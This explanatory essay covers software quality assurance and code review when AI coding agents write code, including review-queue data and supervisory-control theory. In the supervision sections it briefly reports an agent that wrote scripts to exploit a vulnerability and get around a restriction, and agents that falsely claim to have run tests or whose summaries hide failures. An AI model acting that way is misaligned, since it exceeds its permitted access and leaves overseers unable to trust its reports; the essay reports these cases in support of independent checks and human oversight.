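# Quality assurance as supervision when AI agents write and ship code

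## What does software quality assurance do, and who has done it?

Software quality assurance is the part of software development concerned with whether a program works and keeps working. It covers a team's coding rules, its tests, programmers' reviews of each other's code, and the monitoring of a program once customers are using it. For most of its history, people did this work and checked code that other people had written. Coding agents now write much of the code. These are AI systems that take a task, edit a code repository (the store that holds a program's files and their history), run tools and submit the result with little or no step-by-step direction. Agents also write tests, and they produce changes faster than people can read them. Testers and reviewers are therefore moving from inspecting each change to overseeing the systems that check changes, which engineers in other fields call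 supervisory control.

Quality assurance (QA), in the strict sense, tries to prevent defects by improving the process that produces software. Testing, which many people also call QA, finds defects in software that already exists. IBM's *Finding the right balance in AI-assisted QA in software testing* makes the same distinction but calls the defect-finding half "quality control". Its examples of preventive work include setting guidelines for writing tests, enforcing a code style, and building the automated pipeline that every change has to pass through. If testing reveals that a shop charges the wrong delivery fee, the team would be doing quality assurance if it then required every pricing rule to come with worked examples before anyone wrote code for it.

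### One change, from request to production

Suppose an online shop wants to offer free delivery on orders of £50 or more. The change may take only five lines of code, but it can still go wrong in many places.

Software starts as a request, which somebody turns into a specification, a statement of what the software must do. The specification "Orders of £50 or more ship free" leaves open whether the £50 counts before or after a discount code. A conversation at this stage can settle that in a minute, but most later checks will miss it because they compare the program with the specification, which doesn't cover it. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that software meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what its users need. A shop's software could pass verification and still anger customers whose discount code brought their total down to £49. In a similar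 example from IBM, an automated test can confirm that a checkout button works but miss that customers find the whole checkout frustrating.

Next, a developer writes the code and makes a common mistake, giving free delivery to orders of *more than* £50. The programming tools will catch a misspelt name or a number where the program expects text, but they will miss this mistake because "more than" is valid code.

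Tests might catch the mistake. A unit test runs one small piece of a program by itself. For example, it calls the delivery function with an order of £50 and checks that the fee is zero. The expected value of zero is the test oracle, which is whatever determines whether a program's output is right. An oracle can also be an older version of the program or a person looking at a screen. Every test depends on its oracle being right. If the developer misread the specification rather than making a typing error, the expected value will contain the same misreading, and the test will pass.

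Teams often judge their tests by code coverage, the percentage of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. In the delivery example, a test with an £80 order and another with a £20 order together reach 100% line coverage but miss the fault at exactly £50. Low coverage usefully reveals code that no test has run, but high coverage is weaker evidence because a test can run a line without checking the result. Mutation testing measures more directly whether tests catch faults, by planting small faults in the code and checking whether any test fails.

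Faults can also arise when components that work on their own are combined. Suppose the basket keeps its totals in pence and the delivery function expects pounds. Each passes its own unit tests, but together they treat a £20 basket as £2,000, and every order worth 50 pence or more ships free. An integration test, which runs several components together, can expose this if someone includes a small order. An end-to-end test uses the whole system as a customer would. It opens the shop in a browser, puts an item in the basket, pays, and reads the fee on the final page. Such tests are the closest to real use, but they are slow and tend to break for reasons unrelated to the change, so teams usually keep only a few for the most important customer journeys.

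Any of these can serve as a regression test, which the team reruns after each change to check that existing behaviour still works. Here the regression suite would include a check that express delivery still costs money. Behaviour that customers rely on can disappear without any test failing if nobody wrote a test for it.

When the developer is satisfied, they submit the change as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes to be checked before it joins the main codebase. Most teams practise continuous integration, in which developers add small changes to the shared code often, and a server builds the program and runs the tests each time. These tests usually act as a gate, meaning that a change must pass them before it can move to the next stage. Then another person reviews the change. Reviewers can draw on knowledge that appears nowhere in the change, so they are well placed to ask about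 the discount code or remember that the basket works in pence. They are less reliable at finding faults in the surrounding code, which the pull request doesn't display, and faults that appear only when the program runs under load. If the reviewer approves, someone merges (accepts) the change into the main codebase.

Before release, many teams install the new version in staging, a copy of the live system that customers cannot reach. Staging catches configuration errors and missing files, but it seldom has as much traffic as the live system, called production, or the fifteen-year-old customer records with odd characters in the address field that production has. Cautious teams therefore release to a small share of customers first and watch for problems.

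After release, the team monitors error rates, response times and perhaps the share of orders that ship free. A crash shows up within minutes. If the pence-and-pounds fault got this far, the share of free deliveries would jump, and anyone charting it would notice. The fault at exactly £50 produces no error and barely changes these measurements, so it may surface as a complaint three weeks later. When monitoring reveals a problem, the team usually rolls back to the previous version. This restores the old code but doesn't refund customers who paid too much, and if the new version changed how the system stores its data, the old one may be unable to read it.

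Each of these checks misses some problems, but they are useful together because they miss different ones. This holds only while their mistakes are independent. That independence matters a good deal once an agent does several of the steps.

### Who did the checking

In the older arrangement, which some companies still use, developers finished a version and handed it to a separate test department. Testers worked through written scripts by hand, following the steps a customer would take, and reported the faults they found. The advantage of this separation was that testers had no stake in the code and had not absorbed its author's assumptions. But the process was slow. IBM describes manual testing as a frequent bottleneck at the end of development, with incomplete coverage because nobody could try every case.

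Microsoft's software development engineers in test were programmers who wrote code to test other people's code. Kevin Goldsmith, a technology manager who began at the company, recalls in *The Role of QA When Agents Write the Tests* (2026), an episode of his podcast It Depends, that Microsoft often pushed new graduates into this job with the promise that they could become "real" developers later. The promise suggests that testing had lower status than development. The test organisation also had an adversarial relationship with the developers.

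Goldsmith saw most of the alternatives later in his career. At a startup, a champion of Extreme Programming (a method in which programmers write automated tests as they go, often before the code itself) dismissed manual testing altogether. Meanwhile, the industry sent much of its testing to cheaper offshore teams. At Adobe, testers took part in every project from the start, and at Spotify they were full members of the small teams that built each feature. He concludes that testers were worth more, and others valued them more, when they had more context and sat closer to the work. This is one manager's recollection, not a survey, but it fits the delivery example, where catching the discount problem takes someone who knows how the shop's customers behave. Goldsmith also now thinks of a coding agent as "the ultimate offshore tester".

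Alongside these arrangements, another approach spread in which developers test their own code and an automated pipeline reruns the tests on every change. This made frequent releases possible because they no longer had to wait for a testing department to finish its scripts. Many firms kept specialist testers, often to build the pipeline or to explore the product by hand for faults nobody had predicted. But the approach gave up having code tested by someone who had not written it, so a developer who forgets that an order can total exactly £50 will probably leave that case out of both the code and the test.

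### Why a second person approves

Review by a colleague restored some of that outside view and required only a short read. At IBM in the 1970s, Michael Fagan organised formal inspections, meetings in which several engineers went through a program together looking for defects. Hosting sites such as GitHub later made a lighter version routine with the pull request. Reviewers see the changed lines on a web page and can comment beside them, and a setting can block the merge until someone other than the author approves.

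Code review became the usual last check partly because it happens before the merge, when a change is still easy to alter and affects nobody else. After the merge, colleagues start building on it. A reviewer can also judge things for which nobody has written a test, such as whether the change should exist at all. Review was also practical while people typed the code, because writing a change took much longer than reading it, so a team could have a second person read every change without stalling its work.

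Code review does more for a team than find defects. After a review, at least two people understand the change, which helps if the delivery fee goes wrong while the author is on holiday. Newcomers learn the codebase by reviewing other people's changes and reading the comments on their own. Review also records who proposed a change and who accepted it. Companies that handle payments or accounts rely on that record because their auditors often want evidence that no one person can alter a critical system alone. A count of bugs found doesn't measure any of this, so a team that replaces its reviewers with a better bug-finder can lose these benefits without noticing.

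### When the agent writes, tests and submits

A coding agent given the delivery task might read "£50 or more" as "more than £50". It would then write the code that way, write a unit test in which a £50 order pays for delivery, see the test pass, and submit a pull request reporting that the feature works and all tests pass. The code, the test and the description agree because they come from the same misreading, so their agreement is very little evidence that any of them is right. A developer who tests their own work can make the same mistake, but has at least read the code. When an agent writes the code, the reviewer who approves it may be the first person to read it, and has to take on the understanding and accountability that developer and reviewer used to share.

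How much code AI now writes depends on what one counts. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, stated in its amended share prospectus of November 2026 that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had given a figure of more than 80% for May. The prospectus figure has some weight because false statements in a prospectus are subject to legal penalties. But Anthropic is a highly atypical employer because it builds and sells a coding agent.

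Across the profession, the share of code written by agents looks closer to half. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed over 15,000 professional developers between May and July for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). On average, developers reported that agents fully generated about 47% of the code they had produced in the previous month. They wrote about 38% with some AI assistance and 27% by hand. The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. Answers varied widely, and only about 22% of developers left more than four-fifths of their code to agents. These figures are developers' own estimates, and few developers track how much of their code agents write.

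Other counts use different units. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that more than 40% of September's pull requests on GitHub began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. Pull requests are proposed changes of any size, and people may have reworked the drafts. A lower figure comes from *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026), which covers 5,682 repositories behind the open-source packages that other software most depends on. In July, only 5.32% of their commits (saved sets of changes) carried an explicit sign of AI involvement. This is a minimum, since contributors can use AI without declaring it.

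Reviewers' workload depends more on how much code is written than on the share agents write. The amount has grown, and review times have risen with the adoption of agents, as Chen and Stratton found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), using data from 718 firms. At Anthropic, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Europa Press, citing the prospectus. Lines of code are a fair measure of how much there is to read, though a crude measure of work. At the same pace, a reviewer who spent an hour a day on one colleague's code in 2024 would now need more than 45 hours to read a day's output from that colleague.

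## Has human review become the bottleneck?

When code arrives faster than people can read it, either changes wait longer or some of them get less review. People who call review a "bottleneck" often treat these as one problem, but they need separate measures, because a team that merges changes unread will have short waiting times. There is fairly good evidence that review has slowed down in many companies, but the evidence that teams skip it more than they used to is weaker, partly because changes written by people often go unreviewed too.

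### Why a few more changes cause a long wait

Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 10 changes a day and 8 arrive. The reviewers have time to spare, but changes still wait, because they arrive unevenly and some take much longer to read than others. The simplest model in queueing theory, the M/M/1 queue, gives the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review:

average time in days = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

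If a team can review 10 changes a day and 8 arrive, the average review takes 1/(10 − 8) days, or half a day, including the wait. With 9 arrivals it takes a full day, and with 9.8 it takes five days. So 22.5% more changes make the average review take ten times as long. This happens because reviewers can't use the idle time from a quiet morning to review changes that arrive in the afternoon. If a burst of work leaves ten extra changes in the queue, a team that can review two more changes a day than arrive clears them in five days, while a team that can review only 0.2 more needs fifty.

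When more than 10 changes arrive a day, the queue grows without limit. At 12 a day it grows by two a day, so after 20 working days 40 changes are waiting. The queue can also grow because changes get bigger, even if no more of them arrive. If each one takes 50% longer to review, capacity falls from 10 a day to under 7, and the team can no longer keep up with the original 8 arrivals a day.

The model assumes that changes arrive randomly and independently, at a steady average rate. Review times follow an exponential distribution, so many reviews are short and a few are very long. The model treats the team as one reviewer who works through a single queue and never speeds up, takes a weekend off or gives up. Real teams break that last assumption first. When the queue gets long, reviewers skim, authors withdraw changes, and somebody merges an urgent fix without approval, all of which shortens the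 wait. If the team with 9.8 arrivals merged one change in ten without review, the others would take less than a day on average instead of five.

### What Faros measured

The most detailed before-and-after figures come from the *AI Engineering Report 2026* by Faros, which sells software that tracks what engineering teams produce and what they spend on AI. The report covers two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams, including their ticket trackers, code repositories and incident logs. For each team, Faros calculated how much each measure changed between the two quarters with the lowest use of AI tools and the two with the highest. It standardised the measures within each company, then kept only those that had data from at least six companies and a statistically significant correlation with AI use.

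| Measure | Change from low to high AI adoption |
| --- | --- |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Average time in review | +199.6% |
| Median time until the first review | +156.6% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
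| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

A rise of 441.5% means the median review took more than five times as long as before. Faros got the review times from ticket trackers such as Jira, where people mark a task as in progress, in review or done. The review times therefore measure how long a task was marked as in review, including any time when nobody was looking at it.

Other stages also slowed down. The average time a task spent in progress, while developers were writing the code, rose by 225%, slightly more than the average time in review did. Time in testing rose by only 34%. Faros also found that developers dealt with 67% more pull requests a day, and that 26% more unfinished tasks had gone a week without any activity. People who work on more tasks at once tend to take longer to finish each one. So some of the delay may come from how much work teams take on, and hiring more reviewers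 wouldn't fix that.

Developers completed 34% more tasks and 66% more epics, which are large features that take several weeks. The ratio of deleted lines to added lines rose by 861%. This could mean that developers were replacing poor AI-generated code, or that AI let them remove old code they had never had time to clear out. Faros accepts that its data fit either explanation.

Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in this dataset, so the report mainly covers developers who use AI tools, sometimes in an agent mode that edits files directly, and then submit the result themselves. Faros expects every measure to get worse if agents start to work without a person in between, but it has no data on that.

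### Do the Faros figures fit together?

The most alarming number is the 242.7% rise in incidents (failures in live systems) per pull request, but it conflicts with the figures for monthly incidents and merges per developer. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9% while incidents per pull request more than tripled, the number of pull requests must have fallen by 54%. Yet merges per developer rose by 16.2%, so if all three figures describe the same teams, those teams would have lost about 60% of their developers. The bug figures are more consistent with the merge figure, since together they imply about 20% more pull requests per developer, close to the 16.2% that Faros measured.

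The most likely explanation is Faros's method. Faros calculated a percentage change for each team and each measure separately, and a measure needed data from only six companies, so the figures may come from different teams. Averaging the percentage changes can also make the figures seem inconsistent. For example, two teams might each start with 100 pull requests and 10 incidents a month. The first team's pull requests fall to 25 and its incidents rise to 20, while the second team's pull requests rise to 200 and its incidents stay at 10. On average, pull requests are up 12.5% and incidents are up 50%. But incidents per pull request rose by 700% for the first team and fell by 50% for the second, an average rise of 325%. For the two teams combined, incidents per pull request rose by only a third.

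In describing its method, Faros doesn't say how it combined the teams' percentages or how many teams recorded incidents, so outsiders can't confirm that this is what happened. The report also calls the figure the *probability* that a merged change causes an incident, but Faros explains in its online summary that it is a ratio, since one pull request can be linked to several incidents and some incidents are unrelated to the latest merge. Until Faros publishes more detail, the 242.7% is best left out of any argument.

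The rise in monthly incidents is easier to interpret, but it should be compared with the growth in code. If developers merged 16.2% more pull requests and each was 51.3% larger, they changed about 76% more lines. That estimate is rough, since it multiplies averages that may come from different teams. If it is roughly right, bugs and incidents both grew more slowly than the code did, so the code may have been no worse per line, even though customers encountered more failures. Faros plans to examine in a future edition whether bugs and incidents still show an increase after adjusting for pull request size.

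Faros reports that merges with no review by either a person or an AI rose 31.3%, but the report's text doesn't give the starting rate. If 10% of merges went unreviewed before, a 31.3% rise takes that to about 13%. If 40% did, it is now more than half. It is also unclear whether the figure is a rise in the number of unreviewed pull requests or in their share of all merges. If it is the number, about half of the rise could come from the increase in total merges.

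The comparison also doesn't show that AI caused any of these changes. AI use rose throughout the two years, so most teams' high-adoption quarters must have come after their low-adoption ones. The effects of any layoffs, reorganisations or more careful recording of incidents in that time would look like effects of AI. There was no comparison group of teams that kept their AI use low, and the significance filter removed measures with no clear relationship to AI. Faros also benefits commercially if managers decide they need better measurement. I still believe that review slowed, though not necessarily by as much as Faros reports, because Chen and Stratton's data point the same way.

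An earlier Faros report, published in July 2025 and covering more than 10,000 developers, found that developers with AI assistance complete 21% more tasks and merge 98% more pull requests, while review takes 91% longer. These figures are often misattributed to LinearB, a competitor of Faros, or to DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. The mix-up may have started with articles such as Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which presents the company's own figures alongside DORA's survey of nearly 5,000 developers. The two Faros reports also don't establish a trend in which the delay grew from 91% to 441% within a year. They cover different sets of companies, and the increase in merges dropped from 98% to 16% between them.

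### Agents' changes wait longest

LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* covers 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams, grouped by who made the change. LinearB also sells tools for measuring and speeding up software teams. The table gives the 75th percentile, which means three-quarters of pull requests are at or below the value shown.

| Who made the change | Lines changed | Wait until a reviewer starts | Time from then to merge |
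| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent, which also opened the pull request | 293 | 17.6 hours | 6.4 hours |
| A developer with AI assistance | 408 | 8.3 hours | 3.2 hours |
| A developer without AI | 157 | 3.4 hours | 4.2 hours |

In LinearB's report, agents' changes waited 5.3 times as long for review to start as those by developers without AI. Reviewers also took longer to get through changes that agents had opened themselves, according to the report's figures, although LinearB promotes the report with the claim that reviewers get through AI pull requests twice as fast once they start.

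A shortage of reviewers can't fully explain this pattern. If reviewers took changes in the order they arrived, an agent's change would wait as long as a colleague's. Unless agents happen to work mainly for teams with long queues, reviewers are leaving agents' changes until last. Surveys suggest why. Most of the 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) also surveyed 239 practitioners, from 31 countries. Their respondents were willing to review AI-authored changes that were limited in scope, came with a reason and some evidence beyond passing the automated tests, and had a person who would look after the code once it was merged, though an agent's pull request often lacks such a person.

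AI-assisted changes were the largest of the three groups, yet they got through review fastest. LinearB suggests that reviewers may be scanning them for high-level problems without examining every line. If so, reviews can get shallower without a queue forming, and neither waiting times nor a count of unreviewed merges will show it. But review time measures how long a pull request stayed open, so it is only indirect evidence of how carefully anyone read the code. A study by Zhong and colleagues, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, provides contrary evidence. Across 278,790 review conversations, human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

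Many agents' changes never get merged. In the benchmarks report, LinearB found that 32.7% of AI pull requests were merged within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of manual ones. The rate varies widely between organisations. LinearB's *The AI engineering productivity gap* (2026) uses newer data from 253 organisations, collected between February and May 2026. Organisations in the top tenth merged at least 79% of their agents' pull requests, while the cutoff for the top 60% was only 37%. For all pull requests, the cutoffs were 90% and 81%. LinearB blames a lack of ownership more than a lack of ability, since a pull request that no engineer feels responsible for tends to stay open.

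In the newer data, agents opened fewer than 5% of pull requests even in the organisations that used them most. EconoTimes reports 40% for GitHub, but its figure may include drafts that developers submitted themselves. In the companies that LinearB and Faros measure, agents open too few pull requests to fill the review queue, so most of the extra reading must come from developers who submit more and larger changes with AI's help.

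Practitioners' accounts are less dramatic than the telemetry. For *The State of CI/CD in 2026*, JetBrains surveyed organisations about the automated pipelines that build, test and release software. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams using AI told JetBrains that the volume of generated changes slows reviews and makes reliability hard to assess. About 49% of the organisations surveyed used AI for at least one pipeline-related task, but only 8% ran it inside a build or test, so most AI checking still happens outside the pipeline. JetBrains recruited participants through an open call on its own product blog, so people with strong opinions about pipelines are probably overrepresented. It said there that hundreds of people usually take part.

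In Harness' *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026), 29% of 500 engineering leaders said they were spending more time on code review than before. That is a substantial minority, but it is hard to reconcile with a fivefold slowdown everywhere. The two are partly compatible, because a change can wait for days without taking more of anyone's time. In the same survey, 57% said that a person still reviewed every line of AI-generated code.

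### Is anyone looking?

Such statements can be checked against public repositories, where anyone can read the comments on a pull request. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the EASE software engineering conference, examines 33,596 pull requests that agents opened in repositories with at least 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The sample comes from AIDev, a dataset of more than 932,000 GitHub pull requests. Of the pull requests in the sample, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and a person had visibly taken part in the remaining 16%.

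The low overall rate of human review for agents' changes has more to do with which projects use agents than with how reviewers treat an agent's work. When Duma and colleagues looked only at repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, most of the difference in human review between the two groups disappeared. A person had visibly taken part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the people's changes. Agents' changes were slightly more likely to get a review of some kind, at 71% against 65%.

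The form of people's involvement did differ. Among pull requests that got a review, people did the review without AI for 25% of those written by humans and 8% of those written by agents. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with fewer than 2% of their comments on people's changes. Someone who gives such an order may have read the code closely or may only have seen that the check failed. The remaining comments, which the researchers classed as human review, range from detailed criticism to a bare "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

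The researchers also had to treat every pull request without a comment as unreviewed, so the 61% of agents' changes with no trace of a review may include some that a maintainer read and approved silently.

The answer depends heavily on which pull requests are counted and what qualifies as review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) also uses AIDev, but counts only pull requests that had been merged or rejected, in repositories with at least 500 stars. Of 11,048 such pull requests by agents, just 11% had no comment from a person. The selection criteria may help explain this low figure, since projects with more stars probably have more active maintainers, and people may not have reached the undecided pull requests yet. A comment is also weak evidence of review, because it could come from the developer who set the agent to work.

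Amplifying's *Coding Agents* applies a stricter test by checking whether merged pull requests had a human reviewer on GitHub. In a sample of 230 from May and June 2026, 56% did. The share ranged from 33% for Claude Code to 88% for Cursor, though the sample is too small to rank the agents reliably. The median time from opening to merging was 11 minutes for OpenAI's Codex and 25 minutes for Claude Code, so review can hardly be a bottleneck in these projects. The person who asked for the change may often have just merged it.

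The evidence of slow review comes mainly from companies, while the evidence of missing review comes mainly from public repositories. Only Faros measured both in the same teams over time. The claim that people skip review more than they used to therefore rests largely on Faros's 31.3% figure, which has the uncertainties already described. The evidence is much stronger that a large share of agents' changes get merged with no sign that a person evaluated them.

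### Was review ever fast or thorough?

Some engineers would say that agents have only exposed an existing weakness in review. Duma and colleagues cite earlier research in which typical reviews involved few people, a brief discussion and a quick approval. In their own data, 69% of the changes by people had no visible human review either. Long waits are also common when developers submit the code. Among all pull requests in LinearB's benchmarks report, the slowest 40% of organisations took more than 16 hours to start a review and more than 24 hours to finish it, by the same 75th-percentile measure. If review was already slow and shallow, the sensible response is to fix the process, and slowing down the agents would achieve little.

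I find this convincing about the depth of review, but it doesn't explain why waiting times grew within the same teams. A process can be slow for years and still keep up with the work. The queue example shows how such a team's waiting time can grow from half a day to five days with only 22.5% more changes.

The same model supports a common remedy, which is to keep changes small and similar in size. Part of the waiting comes from the occasional enormous change that holds up everything behind it. If every change took the same time to read, the average wait at 9.8 arrivals a day would fall from five days to about two and a half, even with the same total amount to read. Teams can put a size limit in an agent's instructions. But once more work arrives than people can read, splitting it into smaller pieces doesn't stop the queue from growing.

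When human review becomes the bottleneck, a team has to increase its review capacity or send reviewers less work. AI reviewers might take over routine checks. Faros argues against simply adding reviewers or tightening the rules, and would rather have agents test their own work and meet the team's standards before a person sees it. That would help if each change then needed fewer rounds of review.

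LinearB proposes sorting changes by risk. Pearson, in *Code generation is faster than ever, but shipping value isn't*, argues on the company's behalf that a documentation edit shouldn't get the same scrutiny as a change to login code. At 12 arrivals a day, the example team's queue grows without limit, but if a third of the changes can safely bypass human review, the average time for the rest returns to half a day. This approach still skips human review, though deliberately and by a rule, and it helps only if the unread changes don't need more repairs later.

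## What does a tester do when the job becomes supervision?

Every remedy for an overloaded review queue has people read a smaller share of the code and rely more on automated checks. Someone still has to decide what those checks look for, notice when they stop working, and act when a check fails. Pilots and chemical plant operators have worked this way for decades, and researchers who studied them described the job and warned about it.

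### Five functions of a supervisor

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, began working on supervisory control in the 1960s, when he studied how people on Earth might operate a robot arm on the Moon. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to get there and back, so anyone steering the arm directly has to make a small movement, wait to see the result, and move again. Sending a goal and letting a computer beside the arm work out the movements is easier. *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, a set of notes on this research, compares this to managing staff. The supervisor gives directions, and the automation turns them into detailed actions and sends back a summary of the results. Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Each has a counterpart in testing, which the online shop's free-delivery rule can illustrate.

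| Function | A tester's task | For the free-delivery rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Write acceptance criteria, the conditions a finished change must meet | An order of exactly £50 ships free, and the £50 counts after any discount |
| Teaching | Give the agent instructions and limits | The agent may not edit existing tests or the payment code |
| Monitoring | Sample the evidence behind the agent's reports | Open the £50 test and read the fee it expects |
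| Intervening | Stop a release or restore the old version | Halt the release if the share of free deliveries jumps |
| Learning | Turn a failure into a new check | After the pence-and-pounds fault, add a test with a 60p order |

Testers need more than good instructions to keep an agent within limits. *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (Osmani, 2026) gives a sample prompt that tells an agent to leave billing code and existing test assertions alone, to stop and explain if a required check can't run, and never to merge its own work. An agent can ignore all of this. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026), one practitioner describes an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability and got around a restriction on broadcasting messages. About 81% of the paper's survey respondents rated enforcing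 high-risk limits outside the prompt as effective, for instance by denying the agent access or requiring a person's authorisation. A tester who wants the billing code left alone should therefore ask for permissions that block the agent from editing it, in addition to the written instruction.

Monitoring a random sample of an agent's work reveals little about rare faults. If one in 20 of an agent's reports is false, a tester who checks 20 at random and recognises every false one has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one. If one in 100 is false, the chance drops to 18%. Random sampling can show that an agent is often wrong, but a tester looking for a rare, serious mistake has to choose what to check.

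Intervening can fail for mundane reasons. Osmani built a demonstration pipeline that correctly paused a task to ask him for information, but he couldn't work out where to enter his answer.

### How much to automate

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published the best-known scale of automation, which has ten levels. At level 1 a person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. Most arguments about merging code are about the middle levels. At level 5, an agent's pull request waits for someone's approval. At level 6, it merges after an hour unless somebody objects, and at level 7, it merges immediately and then notifies the team.

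They also split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. Mutlu, who teaches the model in a course on interaction design, stresses this point because it means a team doesn't have to choose between doing everything manually and automating everything. An agent could run every test and group the failures by likely cause on its own, while a person still decides whether to release. Parasuraman and colleagues were comfortable with heavy automation of the early stages but more cautious about automating decisions where mistakes have serious consequences.

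That advice is harder to apply to language models because the software that gathers and analyses test results also writes the summary that the person reads before deciding. If the summary leaves out a failure, the release is still officially at level 5, but the agent has in effect made the decision.

### Bainbridge's warning

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", about people who ran industrial plants. She defined irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what might be expected, a definition Friedrichsen quotes in *AI and the ironies of automation*.

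Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the operator with the rest, including emergencies that nobody foresaw. Operators who only watch a plant lose the skill of running it, but they need more skill than before when they take over, because the plant is then behaving abnormally. This problem gets worse as the system becomes more reliable, because operators who seldom have to take over get almost no practice. Watching is also difficult, because people can't keep their attention for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. And a company that installs automation because it outperforms the operator then asks the same operator to judge whether the automation is performing well.

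A tester who approves passing test results all day is in much the same position. But a software team can often roll back a bad release and take an afternoon to understand it, while the chemical plant operator might have had two minutes. The extra time helps only if someone notices the problem, and the delivery fault at exactly £50 doesn't trigger an alarm.

### When the report is wrong

The October 2026 instalment of *Fragments*, a series by the software author Martin Fowler, discussed the shift to supervisory control. Annie Vella, a software engineer, has adapted supervisory control to coding agents. According to Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Autonomous Testing And Control Systems Architecture* (2026), her main point is that the classical theory assumed machines report honestly on what they have done. A coding agent, however, can write a plausible account of work it never did, such as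 running the full test suite.

Older machines can also mislead the people supervising them, but more predictably. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a control-room lamp went out when the system signaled a relief valve to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Engineers can learn the one way such a lamp misleads, whereas an agent can produce a different convincing explanation each time.

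In both cases, the remedy is to check directly what the agent did. The Daily AI in Testing Briefing recommends checks that run separately from the agent and inspect the files it changed and the commands it issued. If the test server's log shows no run, the tester has no reason to believe the agent's claim that all tests passed.

### Twelve ways to trust a test agent too much

A supervisor can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate reports, and independent logs don't prevent that. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) lists twelve forms of overreliance in four groups. Overreliance means accepting an automated system's output without the scrutiny that its reliability calls for. Enoiu defines a test agent as software with some autonomy that notices changes in a program, keeps explicit testing goals, creates, selects or runs tests, interacts with other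 agents or people, and produces evidence.

| What the supervisor accepts | Enoiu's forms of overreliance | An example from the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The aim and method of a test | Test goal, test strategy | The agent tests large and small orders, and nobody asks about £50 |
| The argument that the test proves something | Claim, reason, evidence, test argument | The tester takes 100% line coverage as proof that the rule is right |
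| The result | Test execution, oracle | "All tests passed" hides three skipped tests, or the expected fee is wrong |
| Work that agents hand over or redo | Delegation, escalation, regeneration, maintenance | An agent rewrites an old test and drops the case it was there to catch |

Escalation overreliance is the assumption that an agent will ask for help when it needs to. It matters more than its place in a list of twelve suggests, because a supervisor who checks only when the agent asks has left the agent to monitor its own work.

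To illustrate the problem, Enoiu describes an industrial control system whose requirements have changed. Agent A detects the change and regenerates the boundary tests, which check values at the edge of a permitted range. It then delegates the checks on how inputs interact to Agent B. Agent B reports no failures, but its evidence covers only cases with a single interaction. Agent C flags that an important interaction scenario remains untested.

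Suppose a system shuts a valve when pressure or temperature gets too high, and an operator can override it by hand. A new requirement lowers the pressure limit from 8 bar to 7, so Agent A replaces the tests around 8 bar with tests around 7. One of the old tests may also have guarded against a sensor that once stuck at 8 bar, and if so, that protection is gone. Agent B tests the override at high pressure and then at high temperature, and it works both times, but nobody has tested it with both high at once. The supervisor reads a summary that says the tests are up to date and none has failed, and approves the release.

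Each agent did roughly what it reported. The supervisor wrongly assumed that the new tests kept the purpose of the old ones, that Agent B had covered its whole task, and that an absence of failures was enough evidence. Agent C had found the gap, but the summary obscured it. The supervisor would have done better to ask for a list of the combinations nobody had tested, which takes no longer to read than a list of those that passed.

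Enoiu developed the taxonomy from theories of problem-solving, agent autonomy and argument, but has not tested it, and describes its claims as interpretive in the absence of case studies. Some of the forms overlap. In practice, a tester who accepts a bad reason for a test may be hard to distinguish from one who accepts a bad argument for it. The list also leaves out the opposite error of checking so much that the agent saves no time, which is a serious problem when the review queue is already long. Enoiu proposes studies that use software with known, naturally occurring faults and count how often people accept incorrect claims, inspect the evidence or override the agent. Until someone runs them, the list is useful as a set of questions to ask, but it can't show which mistakes are common.

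### What people do when they supervise agents

There is better evidence on how developers spend their time. Fowler (2026) reported in March, in *Fragments*, that Vella had surveyed 158 professional engineers for a master's degree at the University of Auckland. They came from 28 countries, according to Conffab's *Craft in the Time of Agents*, and over six months their work showed a statistically significant shift from creating software to verifying it. Vella (2026), in *The Middle Loop*, found that they spent less time on almost all of the six tasks she asked about, including design, where many people had expected the time saved on coding to go. Code review was the exception. She calls the new work "supervisory engineering", the effort of directing an AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. Her findings rest on the engineers' own impressions, and she did not measure their time directly.

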